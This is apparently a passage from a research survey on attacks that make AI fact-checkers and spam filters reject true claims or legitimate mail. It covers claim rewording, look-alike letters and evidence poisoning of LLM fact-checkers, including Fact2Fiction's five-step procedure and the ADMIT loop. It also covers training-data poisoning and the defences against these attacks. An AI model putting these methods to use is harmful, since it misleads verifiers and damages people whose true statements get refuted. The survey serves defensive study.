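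The 100 percent figure is less reliable. If a tenth of the rewrites are invalid and spread at random, about four in five claims have at least one invalid rewrite among their 15. An attacker who picks the rewrite that the fact-checker is most likely to reject may often pick an invalid one. The annotators checked a general sample, not the rewrites that the strongest attack selected.

The benchmark labels can be wrong too. Leite and colleagues list the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record as false, although the evidence printed alongside confirms it. When persuasive wording changed the fact-checker's verdict to "true", they counted the change as a false acceptance, but the fact-checker had corrected its earlier false rejection.

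Leite and colleagues compare individual techniques mainly by false acceptances, so their results do not show which technique is best at getting true claims rejected. They did find that vague wording badly disrupts the search for evidence. Replacing "50 days" with "approximately one and a half months", for example, removes words that a keyword search could match. Across the two benchmarks, vague rewrites lowered the share of the correct evidence among the top five search results by 54 percentage points. The error rates in the table assume that the system already has the right evidence, so a real system would face this search problem as well.

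### Typos and look-alike letters

General language models depend much less on FEVER's patterns than a model trained on it, but small spelling changes can still mislead them. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) on FEVER claims altered by 16 kinds of edit. Some edits changed words, for example by adding contractions, repeating a phrase or replacing an adjective with a synonym. Others inserted typos or replaced letters with similar-looking symbols.

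When the prompt included a few worked examples, ordinary typos had attack success rates of 7 to 11 percent. Replacing half the eligible characters with digits and symbols, as in "5candal is a M3xican band", raised the rates to between 28 and 49 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

These rates combine supported claims, refuted claims and claims with not enough information, and they count abstentions as successful attacks. Mamta and Cocarascu give four examples of supported claims that at least one model misjudged after an edit. When "Annie is the title of a work" was written with look-alike letters, Llama refuted the claim, while Mistral and Gemma abstained. All three models abstained on a claim about the wrestling event SummerSlam, and two abstained on a claim about John S. McCain Jr.

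A program that makes random typos can change a fact as easily as a language model can. In the fourth example, the original claim was that *No Way Out* came out in 1997. An edit meant to swap letters also swapped two digits, changing the year to 1979 and making the claim false. Llama and Gemma were right to refute the edited claim, so this isn't a false rejection.

A BERT model trained on FEVER scored 94 percent on the original claims. Adding contractions, expanding contractions and writing numbers as words each lowered its score to between 81 and 82 percent. Many claims contain neither a contraction nor a number, so these edits should have left them unchanged. The similar losses suggest that something else about how the edited test sets were prepared affected the scores, which casts doubt on some of the smaller effects.

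Training BERT on edited claims helped considerably, cutting the success rate of the lighter version of the digit-and-symbol edit from 45 to 15 percent. Putting edited examples in Mistral's prompt cut that edit's success rate from 38 to 23 percent but made the model more vulnerable to several other edits, including inserted letters.

### Rewriting claims for systems that search

Fact-checkers that search the web can often judge a claim correctly despite a typo. Ou and colleagues found that four kinds of spelling change succeeded against one such system, DEFAME, on only 6 to 9 percent of claims. Their rewriting method, DECEIVE-AFC, succeeded on 31 percent and cut DEFAME's accuracy from 78.7 to 53.7 percent.

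The method has three families of edits:

- **Misleading the search.** The attacker uses rare synonyms, replaces names with descriptions, adds irrelevant background or spreads the important words across several clauses, so the system searches for the wrong things.
- **Disrupting the reasoning.** The attacker adds true but irrelevant statements, complicated grammar, speculative phrasing or double negatives, which make it harder for the model to connect the evidence to the claim.
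- **Adding steps.** The attacker turns a simple fact into a chain of relationships, so the system has to identify one person or thing before it can check a fact about another.

For example, an attacker could reword "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" as "It is not untrue that the Polish-born discoverer of radium twice received a Nobel Prize". A person can work out that they make the same claim, but the fact-checker's search engine has no name to match, and its language model has to process a double negative.

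GPT-4o writes a candidate rewording of the true claim and sends it to a stand-in fact-checker, a version of GPT-4o with web search. GPT-4o also evaluates the stand-in's answer, and the method revises the claim for up to ten rounds. Ou and colleagues then tested the final claims on HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME, three fact-checking systems that combine language models with web searches.

During rewriting, a claim must score at least 0.85 for similarity to the original, and each must entail the other. The final evaluation accepts a similarity of 0.7 and requires only that the claims do not contradict each other, but people check the cases that would have failed the stricter tests. The false sentence about Curie winning both prizes for chemistry does not contradict the original, so it could pass the automatic entailment test. The validity of these looser cases therefore depends on the human check.

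In Ou and colleagues' results, the checks during rewriting raised the rate of valid successes from 23.1 to 36.6 percent. The stand-in changed its verdict about as often with the checks (42.1 percent of claims) as without them (43.3 percent), so counting only changed verdicts would have hidden the improvement.

Although Ou and colleagues pool true and false claims, the accuracy, precision and recall they report for some systems are enough to work out the errors on each group. The test set has 817 "positive" and 825 "negative" claims, and these are the implied error rates after the attack:

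| System | Errors on positive claims | Errors on negative claims |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in fact-checker | 60% | 25% |
| HiSS | 40% | 36% |
| LEMMA | 20% | 77% |

The meaning of "positive" is unclear. It could mean true claims, but Ou and colleagues code false claims as 1, the number that normally marks the positive class. If it means true claims, the first column gives the false rejection rates; otherwise, the second column does.

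Either way, the stand-in rejected at least a quarter of the true claims after the attack, and HiSS rejected at least 36 percent. These rates include true claims that the systems already rejected before the attack. The stand-in's false rejection rate rose either from 15 to 60 percent or from 4 to 25 percent, and that of HiSS rose either from 29 to 40 percent or from about 17 to 36 percent.

The results for LEMMA lean the opposite way from those for the stand-in, so the same set of rewritten claims can push one system towards rejecting claims and another towards accepting them. An attacker who wants a particular true claim rejected can't assume that a rewrite that works on one system will work on another.

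This calculation isn't possible for DEFAME, which lost more accuracy than HiSS or LEMMA. Its F1 after the attack is lower than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible for a single class. The figures may be averages over both classes, so the 25-point drop could come from false rejections, false acceptances or both.

### How many rewrites keep the claim

*AtomEval* examines whether apparently successful rewrites still make the original claim. Annotators found that 217 of 420 rewrites by language models were invalid. Some left out an essential fact, while others contradicted themselves or introduced unrelated subjects.

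The benchmark automates this check by breaking each claim into small facts with a subject, a relation, an object and sometimes a modifier. One of its examples is the false claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The film came out in 2007. A rewrite by Mistral-7B changed the year to 2007, which removed the error that the fact-checker was supposed to miss. If three parts of a fact match the original and the fourth does not, the rewrite fails immediately. Otherwise it receives a score:

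Validity = max(0, 1 − 0.3 × (core + conflict + drift) − 0.1 × leak)

"Core" is the share of the original facts missing from the rewrite. "Conflict" measures contradictions within the rewrite. "Drift" is the share of the rewrite's facts that appear in neither the original claim nor the evidence, and "leak" is the share copied from the evidence. Leak has a smaller weight because copying a fact does not necessarily change the claim.

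This check lowered the success rates of nearly all the attacks, but by very different amounts. Every attack targeted a version of Llama 3 trained on FEVER.

| Rewriting method and model | Raw success rate | Success rate after validity check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of style, Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Obscure wording, Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 23.2% |
| Leaving out information, Qwen2.5-32B | 55.5% | 52.0% |
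| Changes of style, GPT-4 | 8.2% | 6.3% |

If a rewrite replaces a name with an accurate description, the checking software may fail to match the two and wrongly treat the subject as changed. Some of the valid edits in DECEIVE-AFC could fail the check for this reason.

All 400 original claims in *AtomEval* are refuted, so its results do not show what share of rewrites of true claims are invalid. That share could be higher or lower. Language models sometimes correct a false claim while rewriting it, as Mistral did with the film's date, which cannot happen when the claim is already true. But a model trying to get a true claim refuted may add a false detail, and the fact-checker would then be right to reject the rewrite. An audit of rewritten true claims would need to check for such additions.

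### True claims rejected without an attacker

Some harmless differences in wording cause false rejections even without an attacker. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3 write claims from economic and social statistics, allowing it to round numbers so that the claims would sound natural. Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 then checked each claim against the data.

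Llama often labeled a claim false if it contained any rounding, until Devasier and colleagues changed its instructions to allow small differences. Qwen3 labeled about 5,500 of nearly 104,000 claims false, also mostly because of minor rounding. The dataset includes only claims that both models accepted, so it excludes many that were accurate by ordinary standards.

An attacker could exploit this by rounding a number in an opponent's true statement, which most readers would consider a fair paraphrase. None of these studies tested how well this works as an attack. The change to Llama's instructions suggests a simple defence, but the instructions would have to say how much rounding is acceptable, because too much tolerance would let false figures through.

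Devasier and colleagues also had a smaller Qwen3 model label simple statistical claims "true" or "false" without any evidence. It labeled 87 percent of the true claims and 91 percent of the false ones "false". Rewording a true claim so that a fact-checker can't find the evidence could exploit this tendency to answer "false", although a system that can abstain may do so instead.

Whether a verifier rejects a true statement can depend on the statement's subject as well as its wording. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested language models that look for security flaws in software with help from static analysis, which examines code without running it. A DeepSeek model refuted 45 percent of true warnings about the code but only 2 percent of true assurances of safety. It also refuted more than three quarters of false warnings and of false assurances, so its greater tendency to refute warnings mainly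 affected true ones.

A language model may also refuse more often to write evidence for one side of a claim than for the other. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied HerO, a fact-checking system in which a model writes an imaginary fact-checking article that the system then uses to search for real evidence. They asked Llama 3.1 to write articles supporting each of 500 claims and, separately, articles refuting them. The model refused at least once for 94 claims when asked for support, but for only 2 when asked for a refutation.

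Many of the refusals may have been for false claims, such as the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, where withholding support does no harm. Bakke and Heggelund do not report how many of the 94 claims were true. The two sets of instructions led the system to retrieve substantially different evidence but barely changed its verdicts. Compared with the normal system, asking for supporting articles raised the share of claims labelled "supported" by 4 percentage points, and asking for refuting articles did not change it.

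## Planting false counter-evidence where a fact-checker searches

An attacker who can't change a true claim can still get it refuted by publishing false evidence against it where the fact-checker will search. In this attack, called evidence poisoning, the search returns the planted documents alongside the genuine evidence. Unlike rewording, evidence poisoning doesn't alter the claim, so the claim is certain to still be true.

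A search usually returns a fixed number of passages, often five or ten, so each planted passage that ranks highly pushes a genuine one out of the results. The verifier then judges the claim on the passages it receives, often without information about who wrote them. Planting false text can also be cheap. Qazi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an attacker could place material in widely used datasets and copies of Wikipedia for less than $60, by buying expired web domains or timing edits to coincide with the copying.

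### Early attacks supported false claims

The first studies of automated evidence poisoning dealt mainly with false acceptances. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022), Du, Bosselut and Manning gave each claim as a headline to Grover, a language model that writes news articles, and added the articles to the evidence. An article tends to agree with its headline, so this method suits an attacker who wants a false claim accepted. The main FEVER tests used only claims labelled "refuted" or "not enough information", and the COVID-19 test used only refuted claims. The accuracy of one FEVER system, KGAT, fell from 71 to 29 percent. Scores also fell sharply for three systems tested on all 300 development claims of SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, but those results combine claims with different labels.

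Two of their findings probably carry over to true claims. Adding 74 million real web articles on the same subjects cut accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, while Grover's much smaller collection cut it by about 40. Documents written about the exact claim therefore reduce accuracy far more than general misinformation does. KGAT also lost more accuracy on claims with too little evidence (from 69 to 16 percent) than on refuted ones (from 73 to 42 percent). Planted text is more effective when nothing contradicts it, which suggests that an attacker can more easily get a true claim refuted if it concerns an obscure person or a recent event than if it is well documented.

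Abdelnabi and Fritz extended the attacks to true claims in 2023, but mostly by hiding evidence. Their planting methods either rewrote existing evidence to agree with a refuted claim or generated new support for claims that were refuted or lacked evidence. Only their hiding methods also targeted supported claims, and hiding evidence required the attacker to replace the original sentences. Planting only requires adding text, which an outsider is much more likely to be able to do. They did, however, turn some supported claims into refuted ones with planted evidence, which they say the 2022 method could not do.

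### Five ways to oppose a true claim

To get a true claim rejected, an attacker has to plant false evidence that opposes it. Qazi and colleagues note that just adding "not" to the claim often produces a sentence that fails to outrank the honest evidence and doesn't sound like evidence to the verifier. They instead used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to oppose each true claim with five tactics. The Amazon example, about an appeal for donations to cover contractors' sick pay, contains one sentence for each tactic.

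| Tactic | What the planted sentence asserts | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| False refutation | Company statements deny any such appeal | The claim is false |
| Contrary authority | A workers' rights organisation reports that Amazon used its own benefit programmes, not outside fundraising | The claim is false |
| Alternative explanation | Wider insurance, more than public appeals, improved staff access to health care | Very little, since the appeal could still have happened |
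| Denial of scope | Sick-leave money went only to full-time corporate employees | The part about contractors is doubtful |
| Absence of records | Internal audits found no trace of a donation campaign | The claim is doubtful, but not disproved |

Only two of the five pieces of evidence would settle whether the claim is true. A careful reader would set aside the alternative explanation and treat the missing records as a reason for doubt. But a verifier that checks for general disagreement between claim and evidence may count all five against the claim.

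Using several tactics also makes a fact-checker's search more likely to find a planted sentence. Each sentence shares different words and ideas with the claim, so a query about contractors may find one and a query about fundraising another. When a search returns several, they look like independent sources that agree, although one model wrote them all.

### What happened to the verifier trained on them

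Qazi and colleagues planted 58,385 sentences in the training evidence of two benchmarks that use real news reports, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW. RAWFC labels claims as true, false or half true, while LIAR-RAW has six labels ranging from "pants on fire" to "true". The planted sentences supported false claims and made the claims in between look closer to one extreme or the other. The researchers then trained a verifier based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to label claims using evidence retrieved from the contaminated collection.

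In the worst case on LIAR-RAW, planted sentences filled 35.2 percent of the top ten search results, although they made up 7.4 percent of the collection. The verifier's F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative loss of 46.9 percent. On RAWFC, where planted sentences made up 3.1 percent of the collection, the relative loss ranged from 1.1 to 15.2 percent.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run. When Qazi and colleagues later averaged five runs to test defences, the loss was 48 to 50 percent on LIAR-RAW but only about 7 percent on RAWFC, roughly the size of the variation between runs. The LIAR-RAW result is solid, but the RAWFC result might be mostly noise. Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to LIAR-RAW's finer labels, where a shift from "true" to "mostly true" counts as an error. The heavier contamination may also have contributed.

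The experiment is weaker evidence about false rejections than the Amazon example suggests. Qazi and colleagues planted sentences only in the training evidence, so the verifier saw none of them during testing. In training, it saw the Amazon claim paired with opposing sentences and the correct label, "true". It could learn from many such cases to ignore evidence, or even to treat opposition as a sign of truth. Either lesson could make it reject a true claim that honest evidence supports, but could equally make it accept a false claim that honest evidence refutes, and the F1 scores combine both errors.

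### Aiming at the fact-checker's own reasons

He and colleagues planted evidence for fact-checkers that were already trained, as an outside attacker would have to. Their targets, DEFAME and InFact, are agentic systems, in which a language model plans its own searches. Both break a claim into smaller questions, which offers some protection. An older attack, PoisonedRAG, writes documents about the claim as a whole. When its documents amounted to 8 percent of the clean evidence, it reversed 57.4 percent of verdicts by a simple system that searches once, but only 42.4 percent of DEFAME's.

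Their attack, Fact2Fiction, gets around this protection by copying the fact-checker's method. It has five steps:

1. The attacker submits the claim and records the verdict and the published justification.
2. A language model splits the claim into as many as ten questions that the fact-checker would probably ask.
3. The model plans a false answer to each question. The answers have to agree with one another and contradict the reasons in the justification.
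4. The model scores each question from 0 to 10 by its importance to the justification, and the attacker divides the planned number of documents in proportion to the scores.
5. The model writes the documents, each at most 30 words long, and puts a likely search query at the start of each so that the search will find it.

If the attacker can plant m documents in total and question k has score wₖ, then that question receives

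mₖ = m · wₖ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

documents, rounded to a whole number. The average claim had 823 pieces of clean evidence, so a budget of 1 percent is about eight documents. Suppose the questions about the Amazon claim are whether the company asked for donations, who would receive them and how the press reacted, with scores of 10, 4 and 2. The attacker would write five documents denying the appeal, two about the recipients and one about the press.

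The table shows how often the attack reversed a correct verdict and how often it caused any wrong verdict, including an abstention or a finding that the evidence conflicts.

| System and its language model | Planted evidence | Verdict reversed | Any wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42.4% | 55.8% |
| InFact, GPT-4o mini | 1% | 46.0% | 65.3% |
| DEFAME, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1% | 24.4% | 41.2% |
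| DEFAME, DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| DEFAME, GPT-4o mini | 8% | 63.6% | 74.7% |
| DEFAME, DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 46.6% | 51.4% |

DEFAME was much harder to mislead when it ran on a stronger language model, so the headline rates of 42.4 and 46.0 percent partly reflect the use of a small model. A stronger model also helps the attacker. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the planted documents, the reversal rate for DEFAME with GPT-4o mini rose from 42.4 to 50.9 percent at the 1 percent budget.

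At the 1 percent budget, the attack reversed nearly half of InFact's verdicts, even though planted documents made up only about a quarter of the retrieved evidence. In DEFAME, they made up 65 percent of the evidence at the same budget and 95 percent at the 8 percent budget.

Some of the wrong verdicts may have occurred without the attacks. The language models ran with a setting that makes their answers vary between runs, and He and colleagues compared attacks with each other but did not do a second run on clean evidence. Their crudest attack, which for a true claim plants a statement that the claim is false, reversed 17.8 percent of DEFAME's verdicts at the 1 percent budget and 18.2 percent at 8 percent. Because the rate hardly changed with eight times as much planted text, a good deal of it could be random variation.

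The main results and appendices don't separate true claims from false ones, so the 114 reversals behind DEFAME's 42.4 percent could be mostly true claims it rejected or mostly false claims it accepted.

### The cost of publishing a justification

Fact-checkers publish justifications so that readers can check their reasoning, but He and colleagues argue that this trades security for transparency, because an attacker can also use a justification to see which facts to contradict. They measured the effect by removing one part of the attack at a time, again at the 1 percent budget.

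Without the justification, the attacker can still plan false answers but can't aim them at the fact-checker's reasons. Removing it lowered the reversal rate only slightly, from 42.4 to 40.9 percent on DEFAME and from 46.0 to 43.4 percent on InFact. Dividing the documents equally among the questions, instead of by each question's importance to the justification, lowered the rate more, to 34.6 percent on DEFAME and 33.6 percent on InFact. At the 8 percent budget, equal division lowered the rate by only 3 to 4 points, since there were enough documents to cover every question.

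These figures probably overstate what an attacker would lose if fact-checkers stopped publishing their reasons. Someone attacking the Amazon claim doesn't need a justification to guess that the existence of the appeal matters more than the press reaction. Even the weakened versions of the attack reversed about a third of verdicts. Secrecy would also hurt people whose true statements are called false, because they can use the justification to find the planted document and dispute it, which a bare verdict would not allow.

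### Winning against honest evidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *ADMIT* that an attacker needs neither the justification nor any contact with the real fact-checker. The attacker first searches the web for evidence about the claim. If the claim is true, the attacker keeps up to five snippets that support it, to approximate the genuine evidence the fact-checker will see. A language model then writes a passage against the claim, and a second model, standing in for the fact-checker, judges the claim using both the snippets and the passage. If the second model still supports the claim, the first analyzes why and tries again, up to 50 times.

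Between 26 and 46 percent of passages succeeded at the first attempt, depending on the benchmark. Later attempts tend to be subtler. In one case, the stand-in was given passages supporting the false claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. It dismissed flat denials and invented legal reforms, but accepted the claim when a passage said that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital and The Hague is the capital in practice. A passage that agrees with part of the genuine evidence and reinterprets the rest lets the verifier accept both the passage and the evidence. The same approach works against true claims. After one attack, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini rejected the claim that Jay-Z approved of *The Grey Album*, a remix of his work, on the grounds that his team had sent a legal demand to stop it and he had never endorsed it in public.

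Wu and colleagues tested the attack on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, health, science and climate. From each they took 50 supported and 50 refuted claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly on clean evidence. They planted five passages per claim and counted only full reversals of the verdict as successes. Across 11 language models, the attack succeeded on 86 percent of claims when the search returned five passages, all of which could be planted. When the search returned ten passages, at least half of them genuine, the attack still succeeded on 75 percent.

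These main results don't separate true claims from false ones either, but they cover equal numbers of each, which sets a minimum for the success rate on true claims. The overall rate a is the average of the rate on true claims, t, and the rate on false claims, f. Since f can't exceed 100 percent, t must be at least 2a − 100 percent. An overall rate of 86 percent means that at least 72 percent of the true claims were refuted, and a rate of 75 percent means at least half were.

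Those averages include claims that some of the models might have got wrong even without an attack, because Wu and colleagues screened the claims only with GPT-4o. Most of this problem doesn't apply to the GPT-4o results.

| Benchmark | Reversed, 5 passages retrieved | True claims refuted, at least | Reversed, 10 passages retrieved | True claims refuted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general) | 81% | 62% | 63% | 26% |
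| HealthVer (health) | 78% | 56% | 59% | 18% |
| SciFact (science) | 95% | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 81% | 62% | 67% | 34% |

The actual rates are higher than these minimums unless the attack succeeded on every false claim. This makes the study the best evidence that planted documents cause false rejections on a large scale. The attacker also used GPT-4o as a stand-in for the target model, which might have made GPT-4o easier to mislead, but with ten retrieved passages it was harder to mislead than the average model.

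In one appendix, Wu and colleagues attacked only true claims, which they made from 100 questions and their correct answers. They trained a smaller model to write passages in a single attempt and planted the results. The success rate rose with the number of passages, but it counts abstentions together with refutations, so it can't confirm the estimates in the table.

Letting the fact-checker plan its own searches didn't help. An agent built on GPT-4o, which wrote its own queries and searched repeatedly, reversed its verdict on 88 to 94 percent of claims when attackers planted five passages per claim. The model's prior knowledge made some difference. On FEVER claims that GPT-4o judged correctly both with and without evidence, the attack succeeded 52 percent of the time. When one of those verdicts was "supported" and the other "refuted", it succeeded 75 percent of the time. Recent or little-known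 events are the least likely to be covered in a model's training data, so it has to rely on search to check claims about them.

The attack costs between 40 and 70 cents for five passages against one claim. Eight of the nine language models asked to write such passages never refused. The ninth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused between 7 and 23 percent of requests, depending on the benchmark.

### Borrowing from search optimisation

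Companies already tailor web pages so that AI search tools will find and cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. An attacker can use the same techniques to promote false evidence. *GPE* models this threat with 638 claims and gives each verifier three documents per claim, zero to three of them poisoned. Two of the four poisoning methods generate misleading text from scratch, one plants a command to ignore the other evidence, and one alters the decisive names, dates or quantities in a genuine article.

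Altering genuine articles reduced accuracy the most. When GPT-5.4 judged each claim in a single step, it chose the correct label out of six for 50.2 percent of claims with clean evidence, 38.7 percent when one of the three articles was altered, and 33.2 percent when two were. An altered article keeps the style and detail of real reporting, and most of its content is true. Changing a date or recipient in a report about Amazon's appeal could be enough to make the claim look false.

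More elaborate ways of using the model were not reliably safer. One method has the model argue for and against the claim before deciding. With GPT-5.4, a single altered article cut that method's accuracy from 51.7 to 9.2 percent. A second score, which gives partial credit for labels close to the right one, fell less, from 82.5 to 61.4, so many of the wrong verdicts must have been one or two steps away, such as "half true" for a true claim. Such a verdict is still damaging to the person who made the claim, though it does not refute the claim.

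The benchmark groups true claims judged false with false claims judged true. It also supplies the poisoned documents directly to the verifier, so it measures their effect after retrieval but not how easily an attacker could get them to rank highly on the real web.

In *ToE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a fact-checker designed to withstand this kind of poisoning. It builds a tree of smaller claims, searches several kinds of source and rates the credibility of each piece of evidence. They report that it scored 4 to 24 percentage points higher than competing methods, with especially large gains on poisoned inputs.

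The system deliberately searches for evidence against a claim so that it doesn't collect only evidence that agrees with it. This helps protect against planted support for a false claim, but it could work against true claims, because the search leads directly to any opposing documents an attacker has planted. The training of the search component may add to the problem, because it rewards documents that change the estimated truth of the claim in either direction. Wang and colleagues also have the system search for supporting evidence and reward it for finding authoritative sources, so the outcome depends on how well it recognises those sources.

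### Filters that also discard honest evidence

A defence against false rejections has to remove the planted documents and keep the genuine ones. If it removes too much of the support for a true claim, the verifier may still reject the claim.

Paraphrasing the claim before searching discards no evidence, since it changes only the query, but it gives little protection. He et al. found that it lowered the reversal rate from 42.4 to 39.4 percent on DEFAME and from 46.0 to 39.4 percent on InFact. The planted documents address the subject of the claim, so they match a paraphrase almost as well as the original wording.

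Perplexity filters measure how improbable a text is under a language model and remove text that reads unnaturally. They were designed to stop attacks that produce gibberish. The perplexity of Fact2Fiction's documents overlaps heavily with that of honest evidence, so a threshold strict enough to catch many of them would also remove many honest documents. Other detectors also struggle to separate planted text from honest text. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a fake-news classifier flagged only 53 of 2,000 planted passages, along with 2 of 2,000 honest ones. The best of 15 anomaly detectors told the two apart 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

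Clustering works better. It sorts the retrieved documents into two groups by similarity and discards the more tightly packed group, on the theory that documents from one attacker resemble each other. He and colleagues found that it cut Fact2Fiction's reversal rate on DEFAME from 42.4 to 26.0 percent. But the share of wrong verdicts of any kind fell by only about half as much, from 55.8 to 47.2 percent, because many claims whose verdicts would have been reversed instead received an abstention or a verdict of conflicting evidence. A loss of genuine evidence would produce this pattern, and genuine reports of the same event can form the tight group because they resemble each other too. He and colleagues don't report how much genuine evidence the filter removed.

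Taking a vote can make the attack more successful. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the claim separately on each of ten passages and then followed the majority, the attack's success rate rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. Honest passages often contain only part of the proof, so each one alone leads to an abstention, while every planted passage is written to be conclusive on its own. Suppose five planted passages lead to a verdict of "refuted", two honest ones lead to "supported" and three honest ones are inconclusive. The true claim loses five votes to two, even though the honest passages together might have proved it. Voting by groups of similar passages reduced the attack's success but did not stop it.

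Qazi and colleagues designed their own filter, GLAD, for fluent planted evidence. It retrieves 20 sentences and keeps the 10 that look least suspicious. For each sentence i, it calculates

suspicion(i) = 0.5 · G(i) + 0.5 · L(i)

G is high when a sentence's embedding is unlike those of the other retrieved sentences. L is high when the sentence's vocabulary is far from that of the largest group of sentences, or when the sentence belongs to a small group. The filter rescales both scores to a 0-to-1 range within each set of results before combining them.

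GLAD removed 70 to 86 percent of the planted sentences. Since it discards half of all sentences, removing them at random would have caught about 50 percent. By that standard, an existing filter called RAGDefender (27 to 38 percent) and the vocabulary score alone (17 to 27 percent) both did worse than chance. Most of what they removed was honest evidence. The vocabulary score was useful only when combined with the other score.

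On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered 73 to 80 percent of the F1 lost to the attack. On clean evidence, it changed F1 by at most 0.012, less than the variation between runs. Qazi and colleagues conclude that an operator could leave GLAD on permanently.

That conclusion is less certain for true claims. GLAD always discards ten sentences, so when none are planted, it discards ten genuine ones. If 7 of 20 sentences were planted and it discarded 5 of them, it would also discard 5 of the 13 genuine ones. Most claims in these benchmarks seem to have enough evidence to remain verifiable after this loss. But a true claim may depend on a single document, such as a company's original notice of its appeal, whose wording differs from all the later coverage. GLAD would tend to discard that document as an outlier, and an F1 averaged over all labels could easily hide such losses.

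GLAD also assumes that most of the evidence is honest. This was true in Qazi and colleagues' attack, where planted sentences filled at most 35 percent of the top results. In He and colleagues' attack on DEFAME, planted documents filled between 65 and 95 percent, so the largest group would probably be the attacker's and the honest documents would be the outliers. Qazi and colleagues did not test GLAD in this case, against an attacker who writes to evade the filter, or against sentences planted in the evidence that a trained verifier retrieves.

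All these defences judge a document mainly by its text, which an attacker controls completely. Wu and colleagues point out that real fact-checkers can also consider the source, publisher and date, which their experiments leave out. Checking these details would help against anonymous posts, although accepting evidence only from established publishers would discard honest evidence from small ones. It would not be enough against the contrary-authority tactic, which attributes the denial to a respected organisation. To reject that sentence about Amazon, the fact-checker would have to look for the cited report and find that the organisation never published it.

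## Making a filter block harmless messages

In the "rogue filter" attack, an attacker trains a spam filter to block legitimate mail. Researchers have carried out this attack on widely used software. Safety filters for language models have a similar weakness, and a few planted words can make them block an ordinary question.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. It trains on messages labelled as spam or legitimate and gives each word w a score:

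P(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain w, and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A word found only in spam scores 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0. Scores for rare words are unreliable, so SpamBayes pulls them towards a default score x:

f(w) = (k · x + n · P(w)) / (k + n)

The number n counts the training messages that contain w, and k sets how much weight the default carries.

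To judge a new message, SpamBayes combines the scores of its most significant words using Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests:

H = 1 − χ²(−2 · Σ log f(w))

The function χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution, with two degrees of freedom for each word. H is close to 1 when the words look like spam. S has the same formula, with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), and is close to 1 when the words look like legitimate mail. The message's final score is (1 + H − S) / 2. By default, SpamBayes accepts a message that scores 0.15 or less, treats one that scores above 0.9 as spam and labels anything in between "unsure".

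### Training mail full of ordinary words

Nelson and colleagues describe a "dictionary attack", in which the attacker sends emails that contain a large part of the English vocabulary. They assume that the victim's organisation regularly retrains its filter on all incoming mail and labels the attack messages as spam. Those labels are correct, so more careful labelling would not stop the attack.

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "tender" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's score P is 0.09. If the attacker sends 101 messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.68. The score of a supplier's name that had appeared in one legitimate message and no spam would rise from 0 to 0.99. But the score of a very common word, found in 1,000 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages, would rise only from 0.33 to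 0.35. The attack therefore works mainly through less common words, which often show what a message is about.

One version of the attack used the 98,568 words of a spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet version was more effective because it included slang and common misspellings. When attack mail made up 1 percent of the training messages, this version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail.

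That figure may combine blocked messages with "unsure" ones. Members of the same group later reported the two separately for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1 percent attack mail. The table shows what happened to legitimate messages.

| Words in the attack mail | Accepted | Unsure | Blocked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Spelling dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
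| Common Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The last row is a theoretical limit, since no attacker can list every word, name and misspelling that might appear in someone's mail. Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" label on a legitimate message nearly as bad as a block, because some email programs move such messages out of the inbox.

The 1 percent share understates the attack's size because each message is very long. When attack messages made up 2 percent of the total, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. If an organisation limited the length of the messages it trains its filter on, the attacker could split the word list among shorter messages, but would have to send many more of them to have the same effect.

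### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who knows roughly what a message will contain can fill spam with the words likely to appear in it, instead of a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a client from seeing competing bids. The contractor sends the client spam that mentions the rival companies, their products and their employees. Once the filter has trained on this spam, the bids may never reach the inbox.

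Tests of this focused attack used 20 legitimate emails and a filter trained on 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails and 30 percent of the words in the target message guessed, the message's label changed 60 percent of the time. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, it changed 32 percent of the time.

When the attack changed a message's label, the new label was often "unsure". In the group's later tests, with attack mail making up 1 percent of a smaller inbox, an attacker who guessed 30 percent of a target message's words got only 5 percent of the targets blocked, while another 65 percent became "unsure". Guessing 90 percent of the words got 79 percent blocked. An attacker therefore has to know most of a message in advance to be confident of getting it blocked. That is plausible for bids, which may follow a standard template, but much less so for personal mail.

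### Defending the spam filter

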